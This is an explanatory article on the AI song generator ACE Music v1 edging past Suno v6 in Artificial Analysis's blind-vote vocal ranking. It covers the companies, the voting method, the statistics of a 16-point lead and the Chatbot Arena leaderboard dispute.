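# ACE Music v1 and its lead over Suno v6 in blind listening tests

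## The two song generators and the companies behind them

The Chinese company Timedomain makes ACE Music v1, a song generator, which is an AI model that turns a text request into a finished recording. Suno v6 is the flagship song generator of the American company Suno. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a ranking of song generators that sing. It bases the ranking on the choices of listeners who hear two songs made from the same request without knowing which model made which. ACE Music v1 entered the ranking in November 2026 with 1160 points. That put it first, 16 points ahead of Suno v6, according to *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

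### What goes in and what comes out

Users can request a song with only a genre and a mood, or write their own lyrics and describe the voice, instruments and structure. ACE Music, Timedomain's website for the general public, also accepts a hummed tune, a few notes on a keyboard, a picture or a video, and Suno v6 also works from audio, images and video. The result is a complete mixed recording with vocals and instruments. In 量子位's trial, ACE Music produced two songs per request, usually in under a minute. Suno's help page *What's new in v6?* gives eight minutes as the limit for one generation.

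A finished recording is hard to change because the voice, bass and drums are combined in one waveform. A user who dislikes the third chord of the chorus can't replace just that chord. Musicians avoid this problem by working from a written score, which lists the song's notes, chords, beats and sections so that a person or a program can read and change them before anyone plays the song.

MIDI is the standard file format for the notes. A MIDI file lists each note's pitch, starting time, length and loudness. It holds no recorded sound, so the same file can play as a piano or a cello, depending on the instrument the user picks in the music software. If the user drags one note upward, only that note changes.

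*YuE2* (2026) is a song model from M-A-P, an open research group whose partner institutions include ACE Studio. It generates a score from the lyrics and a style description, then generates the audio from that score. The scores are in ABC notation, a plain-text format that uses letters for pitches and numbers for note lengths, and the model's page shows them next to the songs. According to 量子位, ACE Music v1 also generates a score first, whereas most song generators go straight from the request to audio.

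Singing is the hardest part of a song to generate. ACE Studio's *AI for Composing Music*, a post on the developer's blog, says that an instrument's pitch, rhythm and timbre behave in fairly consistent ways, while a voice adds language, emotion and phrasing. Timedomain sells singing software, so it has a reason to stress this difference, but the difference is easy to hear. A sung note needs the right pitch at the right moment, as a violin note does, but it also needs a syllable, with a consonant short enough for the vowel to hold the pitch. The singer also has to breathe without cutting a word in half. Mandarin is harder still because the rise and fall of a syllable tells the listener which word it is, and the melody imposes its own rise and fall. 量子位 also cites a shortage of high-quality singing recordings for training and the difficulty of aligning lyrics with sound.

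This is one reason to rank songs with vocals and instrumentals separately, as Artificial Analysis does. ACE Music v1's lead, which made news, is only in songs with vocals. Suno v6 still led the instrumental ranking, with 1148 points, when DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* appeared on 18 November.

### Timedomain, from virtual singers to a song model

Timedomain was founded in 2018, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews, citing the company-data service Tianyancha. From the start, it made singing-synthesis software, which sings notes and lyrics supplied by the user but does not compose its own.

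Sean Zhao, one of the founders, describes how the company began in MuseHub's *Developer Spotlight*. He was a game developer at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, when DeepBach came out in late 2016. DeepBach was an AI that generated music in the style of Bach, and it convinced him that people without training might one day make their own music. He started the company with two friends. Their first engine was concatenative, which means it joined short snippets of recorded singing end to end. The results were poor by Zhao's account, but users still made impressive songs with it, and the founders took that as proof of demand. Guo Jing, the chief executive, came to the same idea through his own experience. As a teenager he asked someone to teach him arranging, took a listening test and was told he had no talent, according to 量子位.

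The company's first popular product was a phone app, ACE Virtual Singer, which it sold abroad as Pocket Singer. Users tapped out a melody on the screen or put new words to an existing tune, and an animated character sang the result. 量子位 puts the launch in 2019. The version history in *ACE Studio*, an entry in the fan-edited encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, lists the first release as version 1.2.0, on 20 April 2020. That number suggests there may have been an earlier test version in 2019, so the two dates may not conflict. The app drew more than a million users in total and about 200,000 a day at its peak, according to 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), a company profile from another Chinese technology outlet.

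According to Moegirlpedia, the company suspended the service on 18 October 2022, citing force majeure. 量子位 mentions external pressure, but neither source gives a specific cause.

Moegirlpedia dates the preview of the desktop program ACE Studio to April 2022 and its public test to 12 July, three months before the phone app went offline. These dates don't support the account in 量子位, according to which the team rebuilt the app as ACE Studio after this blow, when it noticed that many of the remaining users were professional musicians. The account in 硅星人 fits better. In that account, the app had grown large, and the team saw that the clearest demand came from professionals who wanted to save time and money in production, so it began building for them.

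The paid edition came out on 16 October 2023 and sold badly at first. Daily income once fell to a few hundred dollars, and the team visited North American trade shows and producers to rework its prices and how the program fitted into a musician's day. By October 2026 the company had 100,000 paying users and monthly revenue of $2 million, 硅星人 reported.

Work on a model that generates whole songs began only in March 2025. Guo has said that his greatest regret is not starting sooner. By then, Suno had turned AI music from a specialist's tool into something anyone could play with. Both 量子位 and DoNews emphasize the speed of the work, saying it took 18 months to reach first place. March 2025 to November 2026 is actually 20 months, but the difference is minor.

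DoNews thinks the company's years of work on singing synthesis helped, and observes that ACE Music won the vocal ranking, which measures the company's specialty. That's plausible, since a team that has spent seven years listening to synthetic voices should know what goes wrong with them. However, the technical link is weaker than it sounds. In *ACE Studio 2*, a review for the recording magazine Sound on Sound, Walden (2026) tried an early whole-song feature inside ACE Studio and noted that its vocals came from the generative model, not the program's own singing engine. If ACE Music v1 works the same way, it benefited more from the company's experience than from its existing software.

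The company closed a funding round of nearly $40 million in September 2026. The investors included the venture firms CCV, Shunwei Capital and Alphaist, along with the investment arm of a large technology company that neither Chinese outlet names.

### Three products with nearly the same name

In the press Timedomain usually goes by ACE, and its product names are easy to mix up.

ACE Studio is the desktop program for professionals, which the company's announcements describe as its flagship. A user places MIDI notes on a timeline, types lyrics onto them and chooses a voice, and the program renders a sung performance. The user can then correct a single word and listen again. Walden writes that a user can also sing a rough take into a microphone and have the program extract the pitches and words as MIDI. In October 2026 the program offered more than 160 voices and more than 40 instruments. In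 March 2026 Walden listed permanent licences at $497 and $660 with tax.

ACE Music is a website with a simple mode, where users describe the song they want, and a custom mode, where they can supply their own lyrics, melody and chords.

ACE Music v1 is the model that Artificial Analysis ranks. Its 1160 points reflect how listeners liked its recordings, not the editing tools in ACE Studio or the convenience of the website. In October, 硅星人 called the company's in-house music model ACEx and reported that it needed about 30 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to generate a four-minute song, at roughly a fifth of the cost of Suno v5.5. It is unclear whether ACEx is the model that entered the ranking a month later as ACE Music v1, so those speed and cost figures may not apply to ACE Music v1.

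### Suno and the v6 family

Suno is a much bigger company. It started in 2022 and is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Sacra's investor research page *Suno*. By its own count, more than 100 million people have used its products. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports more than 2 million paying subscribers, annual recurring revenue above $300 million as of February 2026, and a valuation of $5.4 billion in a funding round that June. (DoNews mistakenly gives the $5.4 billion as the amount raised.) Rivals have often claimed to beat Suno since AI music took off in 2023, but 量子位 points out that they were comparing themselves with an older Suno model or relying on their own internal tests.

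Suno released the v6 generation on 9 September 2026, about two months before ACE Music v1 overtook it. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), by Suno's co-founder and chief executive Mikey Shulman, presents three models. The one named v6 is for paying subscribers who know what they want, and Shulman promises reliable, polished results in every style. Subscribers also get v6-wild, which is less predictable by design and meant for people looking for ideas. v6-mini is faster and cheaper to run, and it is the only one open to users who don't pay. All three let users change part of a song, even a single word of the lyrics, by describing the change in plain language, while the rest stays the same.

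Suno developed the models with Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies; the music company BMG; and Believe, a French distributor that also owns TuneCore, a service for independent artists. Warner, Sony and Universal were parties to the lawsuit that the Recording Industry Association of America brought against Suno in 2024, and Warner settled in November 2025. Believe was still refusing to distribute songs made with Suno in April 2026. Suno also faces lawsuits from the publisher Round Hill, which sued in August, and from a group of musicians including Jason Isbell, who filed a class action shortly before the launch, accusing Suno of exploiting their identities without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit.

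Suno is retiring all its earlier models. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to the settlement with Warner; Shulman mentions the retirement in one sentence and leaves the settlement out. The article's headline is slightly premature in including BMG. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that the company had built v6 from the ground up and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's own users, with some technical lessons and listener preferences carried over from the older models. Music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists was still being added at the time.

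Suno v6, which ACE Music v1 overtook, was a new model trained on different and legally safer music, rather than a refinement of the one Suno had been developing since 2023. Suno may have given up some quality to make that change, but it isn't possible to tell from the launch announcements, since every company calls its newest model its best.

### What the two services cost

The ACE Music prices below are those 量子位 reported in November 2026. Suno's monthly prices come from *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026) by CostBench, a price-tracking site, and its download limits come from Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. The yearly prices and most of the song allowances come from Suno's *Start making music for free*, a version of the plan page from before v6, and may have changed since. The Premier song allowance is an older figure from Sacra.

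| Plan | Price per month | Songs | Downloads | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music, free | $0 | up to 10 a day | none | no |
| ACE Music, Creator | $9.90, or $7.90 with yearly billing | up to 500 a month | yes | yes |
| Suno, free | $0 | about 10 a day | 7 in total, ever | no |
| Suno, Pro | $10, or $8 with yearly billing | up to 500 a month | 20 a month | yes |
| Suno, Premier | $30, or $24 with yearly billing | up to 2,000 a month | 60 a month | yes |

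The cheaper paid plans cost almost the same. The practical difference is that Suno caps downloads. A Suno Pro subscriber can generate hundreds of songs a month but download only 20 of them. Suno says the cap is meant to make it harder for bad actors to export music in bulk.

The free plans are a poor way to repeat the comparison at home. Suno's free plan provides v6-mini, not the v6 model that placed second to ACE Music v1.

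## How the blind votes were collected and what they showed

Someone comparing ACE Music with Suno at home would face other problems besides the free plan. One song might be louder, the listener might already prefer one company, and they might be tempted to keep generating songs until one model produced a good one. Artificial Analysis tries to remove these problems with blind pairwise tests, and it turns thousands of listeners' choices into a rating for each model on a scale like chess's Elo. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* has enough detail to follow one vote from start to finish.

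### From one request to two songs

Artificial Analysis starts each vote with a request from a set it assembled to cover a range of musical styles. It adds requests from the public after reviewing them. All the models work from this set, so a company can't pick the requests that suit its own model. During the review, the firm can also drop requests that wouldn't produce a fair pair. For example, Axios reported that Suno blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

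Requests from the public must be 25 to 200 characters long, which leaves room for a genre, a mood and a subject. *登顶全球第一* (2026), an article by the technology outlet Machine Heart on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), tried out ACE Music with a request that would fit easily, for a funk song with slap bass about a perfect day off. The ranking doesn't test the features that let people start from finished lyrics, a hummed tune or their own chords.

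Each request has one genre label, such as pop, hip-hop or jazz and blues, and Artificial Analysis calculates separate ratings for each genre with enough votes. The overall rating depends on the mix of genres, so a model that is excellent at pop and poor at jazz will do better on a set with more pop. The firm doesn't give the share of each genre or the languages of the songs. Language could matter for ACE Music v1, since 量子位 thought its Chinese singing had more room for improvement than its singing in other languages.

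Each model then writes its own lyrics and sings them. Artificial Analysis supplies no lyrics and admits a model to the vocal ranking only if it can produce both words and singing from a simple request. Casual users work this way, so the test is realistic for them. But listeners judge the words and the singing together, so witty or clichéd lyrics can outweigh the quality of the voice.

In its article, 网易 treats this breadth as a strength, arguing that the vocal ranking is more informative than the instrumental one because a song with vocals needs lyrics, melody, singing, emotion and arrangement all at once. That's fair for judging which model makes the best song from one sentence. But the ranking doesn't show a songwriter with finished lyrics which model sings better, because ACE Music v1's lead could come from its singing, melodies or lyrics.

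Artificial Analysis generates the songs itself, one per model for each request, so companies can't send in their best attempts. It keeps each model's settings the same for every song. Where a provider allows it, the firm also uses a fixed seed of 42, the number that starts a model's random choices.

Judging one track per request hides how uneven a model is. A model whose songs are all decent could win as often against the rest of the field, and so get the same rating, as one whose songs are wonderful half the time and broken the other half. Users would quickly notice the difference. ACE Music returns two songs per request, and at those odds a user who keeps the better one would get a wonderful song from the erratic model three times out of four. Shulman promotes Suno v6 as reliable, which this design can show only indirectly. The deliberately less predictable v6-wild wasn't in the vocal ranking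 at the time of the standings in the table below.

The songs last about three minutes, or as close to that as a model supports. This makes listeners less likely to compare a short sketch with a full-length song, but it excludes long songs, so they can't judge whether Suno v6 can keep a song coherent for its full eight minutes.

### Evening out the sound

Listeners tend to prefer the louder of two similar recordings, even when they don't notice the difference in volume. To keep companies from exploiting this by making their models' output loud, Artificial Analysis adjusts every song toward the same average loudness, −16 LUFS (a scale designed to match perceived loudness). It changes the volume of the whole song by the same amount, without compressing it or altering the balance of bass and treble, so the contrast between quiet and loud passages remains, as does any muddiness in the mix.

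The correction isn't perfect. A digital recording has a maximum level, and a soft song with sharp drum hits may reach it before its average is high enough. The firm stops raising the volume just short of that level to avoid distortion, which leaves such songs slightly below the target. The correction also matches only the average loudness over three minutes. A song that opens with a quiet piano and builds to a big chorus will therefore start more softly than one that stays at the same level throughout, and a listener who votes early will hear mostly the soft part.

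Artificial Analysis then converts every song to a 320 kbps MP3 and removes the embedded artwork and any data that could identify the provider. Few people would hear a loss in quality at that bitrate, but the votes don't reflect whether a model can deliver uncompressed studio files, which might matter to a producer.

### Ten seconds and a choice

Evaluators must hear at least 10 seconds of each song before voting. The model names and logos stay hidden until the vote, so brand loyalty or excitement about a newcomer doesn't affect the decision. Because the names appear after each vote, someone who votes hundreds of times could learn to recognize a model by its sound. That would take some skill, but the methodology has no safeguard against it.

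The 10-second rule stops people from voting as soon as a song starts, but ten seconds is only about 6% of a three-minute track. In many songs the singer hasn't come in by then, so an evaluator could vote in the vocal ranking without hearing any vocals. An older version of the public voting page, Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard*, seems to have required only five seconds.

Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how long evaluators actually listen, but its sample counts give some idea of the work involved. On 3 November 2026, the 13 models in the vocal ranking had 41,542 samples between them. If each vote adds one sample to each of the two models compared, that's 20,771 votes. Hearing both songs in full every time would take more than 2,000 hours, compared with about 115 hours at the 10-second minimum, so anyone doing or paying for the listening has a reason to keep it short.

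Artificial Analysis counts only votes from what it calls "validated private evaluators" toward the rating. The public can still vote in the Music Arena, the firm's website for these comparisons, but those votes don't affect the rating. If they did, a company could ask its fans or employees to vote, and even honest visitors might be mostly Suno users who are used to its sound. Artificial Analysis also states that it takes no money from providers for listing them or for favourable results.

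It doesn't explain who the evaluators are, however, or how it validates them. They could be musicians, sound engineers or people who do online tasks for pay. Their number matters too, because 20,000 votes from 20 people would reflect a much narrower range of tastes than the same number from 2,000. So do their ages, countries and languages, since a listener who doesn't understand Mandarin, for example, can't judge how clearly a model sings it.

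*Music Arena* (2025) describes a more open academic project with the same name as the firm's voting site. Visitors write their own requests, hear songs from two systems and give their preference. This is closer to ordinary use than judging songs a stranger requested. The project publishes the votes at regular intervals, so other researchers can check the ranking or divide the votes in new ways. But because anyone can take part, the project has less control over who votes than a private panel does. For a contest between two companies with money at stake, the private panel is probably the better choice, but it requires more trust in the organizer.

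### The vocal ranking in November 2026

The table gives the vocal ranking that Artificial Analysis published on 3 November, with ACE Music v1's mid-November rating added at the top. The 95% confidence interval is the range around a rating that reflects chance error. The places column lists the positions a model could plausibly have held before ACE Music v1 entered, based on the firm's simulations of the whole ranking.

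| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Plausible places | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music v1 (mid-November) | 1160 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126 to 1162 | 1–2 | 3,037 |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114 to 1150 | 1–2 | 3,151 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084 to 1120 | 3 | 3,107 |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045 to 1081 | 4–5 | 3,097 |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033 to 1069 | 4–6 | 3,164 |
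| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 1030 to 1066 | 4–6 | 3,158 |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998 to 1034 | 7–9 | 3,220 |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1002 | 984 to 1020 | 7–12 | 3,259 |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | fixed | 7–12 | 3,299 |
| Eleven Music | 999 | 981 to 1017 | 8–12 | 3,214 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 980 to 1016 | 8–12 | 3,206 |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 990 | 972 to 1008 | 9–12 | 3,337 |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 946 to 982 | 13 | 3,293 |

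Mureka comes from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, which released V9.5 on 18 August, according to a notice from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, *昆仑万维发布AI音乐生成模型Mureka V9.5* (2026). Lyria is Google's song generator, and Eleven Music is from the voice company ElevenLabs.

量子位 reported a rating of 1160 for ACE Music v1 on 15 November, and 网易 gave the same number five days later, citing a post by Artificial Analysis on X. In 网易's list, Suno v6 and v6-mini kept their earlier ratings, and Mureka V9.5 had dropped one point to 1101.

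Artificial Analysis lists a model once it has a minimum number of votes, but doesn't specify the minimum. ACE Music v1 may therefore have taken first place with far fewer than the roughly 3,000 samples behind each of its rivals, which would give its rating a wider confidence interval. The Chinese reports also omit ratings by genre. ACE Music v1 could be slightly ahead in every genre, or far ahead in a few and behind Suno in others, which would matter to a user who makes only one kind of music.

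NetEase argues that the 16-point lead is substantial because it's larger than the 12-point gap between second and third place. That gap is a poor basis for comparison because Artificial Analysis gave both Suno models a plausible rank of first or second, which means its votes hadn't settled which was better. A lead of more than 12 points can therefore still be uncertain.

The comparison may also be less flattering to Suno's paid flagship, v6, than to ACE Music v1, because evaluators liked the free v6-mini almost as much as v6. The gaps that stand out are further down the table, where Mureka V9.5 trails v6-mini by 30 points and leads the next model by 39, and no other model could plausibly have taken its place in the ranking.

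The ranking covers only a selection of music models, so headlines calling ACE Music v1 first in the world somewhat overstated the result. Artificial Analysis selects models by their importance in the industry and their performance, and it generally tests those that developers can access through a programming interface. The 13 models on 3 November came from only six product families. 网易 itself names competitors that weren't among them: Udio, Tencent Music's VEMUS, the third generation of ByteDance's 海绵音乐, and Alibaba's HappyShrimp. The ranking's evaluators hadn't heard these models, though quite possibly none of them would beat ACE Music v1.

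### The instrumental ranking

DoNews reported that Suno v6 ranked first on instrumentals with 1148 points, but it didn't give a ranking for ACE Music v1. The firm that runs the blind tests includes a model in the instrumental category only if the model lets users turn off vocals.

An older list, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* as it stood on 23 September 2026, shows what the field looked like before Suno v6 entered.

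| Model | Rating | Margin (95%) | Plausible places | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | 1177 | ±17 | 1–2 | 2,237 |
| Suno V5.5 | 1171 | ±15 | 1–2 | 2,222 |
| Mureka V8 | 1143 | ±13 | 3–4 | 3,130 |
| Suno V5 | 1137 | ±14 | 3–4 | 2,713 |
| StepAudio 3 Music | 1113 | ±14 | 5–6 | 2,212 |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1102 | ±13 | 5–6 | 2,959 |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1085 | ±14 | 7 | 2,208 |
| Suno V4.5 | 1065 | ±20 | 7–10 | 965 |
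| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 1063 | ±13 | 8–9 | 2,949 |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1050 | ±14 | 9–10 | 2,170 |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 1035 | ±14 | 11–12 | 2,759 |
| FUZZ-2.0 Raw | 1034 | ±22 | 10–13 | 687 |
| FUZZ-1.1 Pro | 1014 | ±22 | 11–16 | 733 |
| Eleven Music | 1002 | ±22 | 13–16 | 697 |
| Lyria 2 | 1000 | ±0 | 15 | 557 |
| FUZZ-2.0 | 998 | ±23 | 13–16 | 666 |

Ratings can only be compared within the same list, so Mureka V9's 1177 points here don't show that it was better than ACE Music v1, which had 1160. In the November vocal ranking, Artificial Analysis fixed MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000 and measured the other models against it. The September instrumental list apparently used Lyria 2, an old Google model, as its fixed point, since that model stands at exactly 1000 with no margin of error. A weaker fixed point raises the ratings of all the models above it.

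The gap between two models that appear in both lists is more useful. Mureka V9 led Lyria 3.5 by 92 points on instrumentals but by only 12 on songs with vocals. Either Mureka's advantage really is smaller on songs with vocals, or the listeners behind the two lists had different tastes. The second explanation is plausible because Artificial Analysis seems to have changed whose votes it counts between the two dates.

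### Was ACE Music v1 the first to beat Suno?

量子位 wrote that no model had ever beaten Suno's newest flagship head-on in Artificial Analysis's rankings. 网易 went further, claiming that Suno's flagship had held first place continuously since Artificial Analysis first listed it. DoNews wrote that Suno had ranked first for three years in a row, which would mean since shortly after December 2023, when DoNews says Suno officially launched its product.

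The September instrumental list contradicts the broad version of this claim, because Mureka V9 was in first place, six points ahead of Suno V5.5. V5.5 was no longer Suno's newest flagship, since v6 had come out two weeks earlier but hadn't entered the list yet. That makes 量子位's wording technically defensible, but Suno still didn't have an unbroken run at the top. Six points is also a very small lead, and either model could plausibly have ranked first. But the press counts first place as a victory for ACE Music v1, and by that standard Mureka V9 had won too.

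In an earlier case, Machine Heart's *Why Enterprises Are Switching from Suno to the Homegrown AI Music Platform* reports that Mureka V8 ranked first in the world at Artificial Analysis for both vocals and instrumentals, ahead of Suno. Machine Heart also wrote the article on 网易, so the same outlet has published both claims. The Mureka article is a weak source because it consists largely of stories about satisfied Mureka customers and is available here only as a summary on another website. The September list is consistent with the instrumental claim, with V8 six points above Suno V5. Only the article supports the vocal claim, which would matter most for ACE Music v1's record.

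Those earlier lists were probably based on public votes. In September, Artificial Analysis attributed the instrumental ranking to "blind user votes in the Music Arena", and its older voting page described the results as "crowdsourced preferences" and invited visitors to take part. By 3 November, the firm was crediting the vocal ranking to its private evaluators. The sample counts are consistent with such a change. In September they ranged from 557 to 3,130, as expected if votes had accumulated while models were added and removed. In the November vocal ranking they ranged only from 3,037 to 3,337, which looks more like an organized round of listening.

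Discounting Mureka's lead because it came from a less controlled crowd would also make Suno's record much less impressive. If the firm changed the description when it changed the voters, private evaluators had been ranking models for less than eight weeks when 量子位 reported ACE Music v1's win, and "never beaten" would cover only those weeks. ACE Music v1 can fairly be called the first model reported above Suno's newest flagship in the vocal ranking since the private evaluators took over.

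## How much a 16-point lead proves

A 16-point lead means listeners can be expected to pick ACE Music v1 over Suno v6 in about 52 of every 100 comparisons. DoNews first denies that the win was luck or a fluctuation in the ranking, but later calls the lead slight and the win partly accidental. The published numbers support the later description.

### From points to wins

Artificial Analysis turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two sides. It assigns each song generator a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the scale used in chess, the formula is:

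P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's rating minus the second's, and P is the chance that the first model wins. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model 400 points ahead wins 10 times out of 11. For d = 16, 10^(−0.04) is about 0.912, so P is 1/1.912, or 52.3%.

The firm chooses the ratings that make the votes it collected most probable. It uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. A win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, unlike in a simple win percentage.

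Artificial Analysis calls its scale "Elo-like" without saying whether it uses the usual scale factor of 400, but its confidence intervals fit that value well. With that factor, 13 evenly matched models with about 3,100 votes each would have margins of roughly ±17 points, and the firm reports ±18. The table applies the formula to some of ACE Music v1's other rivals, using the ratings given earlier.

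| Opponent | ACE Music v1's lead | Expected wins per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 16 | 52 |
| Suno v6-mini | 28 | 54 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 59 | 58 |
| Lyria 3.5 | 109 | 65 |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 160 | 72 |
| Melodia v3 | 196 | 76 |

One person would struggle to notice ACE Music v1's 16-point lead over Suno v6. If a listener with typical tastes compared ten pairs of songs from the two models, there would be a 43% chance that ACE Music v1 won more of them, a 32% chance that Suno v6 did, and a 25% chance of a tie. Even the last-place model should beat ACE Music v1 in about a quarter of comparisons.

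### Could the lead be chance?

Even if two models were equal, one would usually finish a few points ahead by chance. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, indicates how large that gap is likely to be. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so Suno v6's margin of ±18 points corresponds to a standard error of about 9.2 points.

Suppose ACE Music v1's unreported margin is also ±18, and that the errors in the two ratings are independent. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of 9.2² + 9.2², or about 13. The lead is 1.2 times that, below the 1.96 researchers usually require. Two equally good models would end up at least 16 points apart about 22% of the time.

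This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty in ACE Music v1's lead, because the errors in the two ratings aren't fully independent. Both ratings are measured relative to MiniMax Music 3.0, whose rating is fixed. If MiniMax had an unlucky run of votes, both ratings would be too high, but subtracting one from the other would cancel that shared error. Suno v6's ±18 is the margin of error on its distance from MiniMax, and the distance between any two models with similar numbers of votes should have about the same margin.

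On that reasoning, the lead is 16 points, give or take 18, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in Suno's favour to 34 in ACE's. The lead is now about 1.7 standard errors from zero. Two equally good models would end up at least this far apart about 8% of the time, which is closer to the usual 5% threshold but still above it.

In the November vocal ranking, Eleven Music v2.5 was seventh with 1016 points, also 16 points ahead of MiniMax Music 3.0. When Artificial Analysis simulated the ranking, it still found that MiniMax could plausibly be seventh.

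All this assumes that ACE Music v1 had about as many votes as its rivals. If it had only 1,000, the standard error of the lead would go back up to about 13. But the model may have caught up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm temporarily shows new image models to evaluators more often, and it may do the same with songs.

Missing the 5% threshold doesn't mean the models are equal. Someone who began with no opinion could put the chance that ACE Music v1 is truly ahead at about 96% if it had 3,000 votes, or 89% if it had 1,000. I'd put the chance lower, because ACE Music v1 made the news by coming first, and the top model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. So the true lead is probably a bit smaller than 16 points.

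The advantage is small in any case. The range from −2 to +34 points corresponds to ACE Music v1 winning between 49.7% and 54.9% of comparisons with Suno v6.

Close finishes like this are common. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) announced that an Alibaba speech model had taken first place with a rating of 1,219, give or take 16, when only 24 points separated the top five. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's blind-vote rankings, is stricter and treats models as tied when the gap between them is within the margin of error. By that rule, ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 would share first place.

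### How many votes would settle it

The simplest way to settle the matter would be to have listeners compare only these two models. If ACE Music v1 won 52.3% of about 1,800 votes, the 95% confidence interval would just exclude 50%. But if its true win rate were 52.3%, a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time, because the observed rate would fall below 52.3% in about half of such tests. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 3,700 votes.

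Artificial Analysis has probably collected far fewer direct votes between ACE Music v1 and Suno v6. Suno v6's 3,037 samples in early November were spread over 12 opponents, or about 250 each if the firm paired models evenly. In 250 votes, a 52.3% win rate is about 131 wins to 119 losses.

The Bradley–Terry model makes up for much of this by using indirect evidence. If ACE Music v1 beats Mureka V9.5 more often than Suno v6 does, that counts in ACE Music's favour. With 3,000 votes for each model, the full set of votes measures the gap between ACE Music and Suno about as precisely as 1,400 direct votes would. A 16-point lead would just clear the usual threshold with around 3,800 votes for each model. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size would require nearly 8,000 for each.

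Chatbot rankings have collected many more votes. IT之家 lists one model at 1507 points, plus or minus 5, based on 27,189 votes. With margins that narrow, a 16-point lead would be clear. Music is slower to judge because evaluators have to listen in real time.

The indirect evidence, from comparisons with other models, is useful only if a single rating per model can predict which of two models listeners will prefer. Musical preferences may not fit that pattern. For example, ACE Music v1 could have earned its rating by beating weaker models unusually often while narrowly losing to Suno v6. Their head-to-head results would help rule this out, but the ranking page doesn't include them.

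### When votes aren't independent

The firm's confidence intervals treat every vote as independent, so they may be slightly too narrow if votes from the same evaluator or on the same request tend to agree. The firm acknowledges this on its image page, and it uses the same rating method for music.

Votes by the same evaluator or on the same song probably do agree to some extent. An evaluator who dislikes heavily processed voices will bring that dislike to every vote. Each model also makes only one song per request, so a song with a botched chorus can lose repeatedly to different opponents.

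The number of requests in the music set isn't public. If there were 200, each of Suno v6's songs would have received about 15 votes, and a correlation of only 0.05 between votes on the same song would increase the margin of error by about 30%, from ±18 to ±23. More votes on the same songs would only partly help, so the firm would need more requests and more evaluators.

Careless voting is less of a threat to the result, because random votes would make a real lead look slightly smaller. If a fifth of the votes were random, a true win rate of 52.9% would show up as 52.3%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, about one comparison in five is a quality check with an answer that most people agree on, and the firm throws out all the votes from a session that fails. It also randomizes which video appears on the left. The music methodology mentions neither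 precaution, though the firm may well use both.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Companies can also distort a ranking by choosing what to submit. The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models from 42 providers, using about two million votes. Some of its authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

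Their main complaint was that Chatbot Arena let companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the rating of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of many ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest rating is likely to be one raised by luck.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 points and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is one point larger than ACE Music v1's lead over Suno v6. The margins of error, around ±20, were similar to those in the vocal ranking.

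They then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had looked about equally promising in Cohere's internal tests. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059 points, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That's true, but the noise was still large enough to move a model past four competitors.

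The two sides disagreed much more about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on how widely Singh and colleagues chose to spread the simulated ratings. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. It also promised to mark some heavily tested models as provisional until they received 2,000 new votes.

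LMArena also argued that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that helping companies find their best model is good. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed with LMArena's first replies on social media. He thought they avoided the main problem, which was that companies had an incentive to enter dozens of versions and show only the winner.

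LMArena's estimate seems more realistic to me for versions that differ only by luck, but even 11 points would be more than two-thirds of ACE Music v1's 16-point lead.

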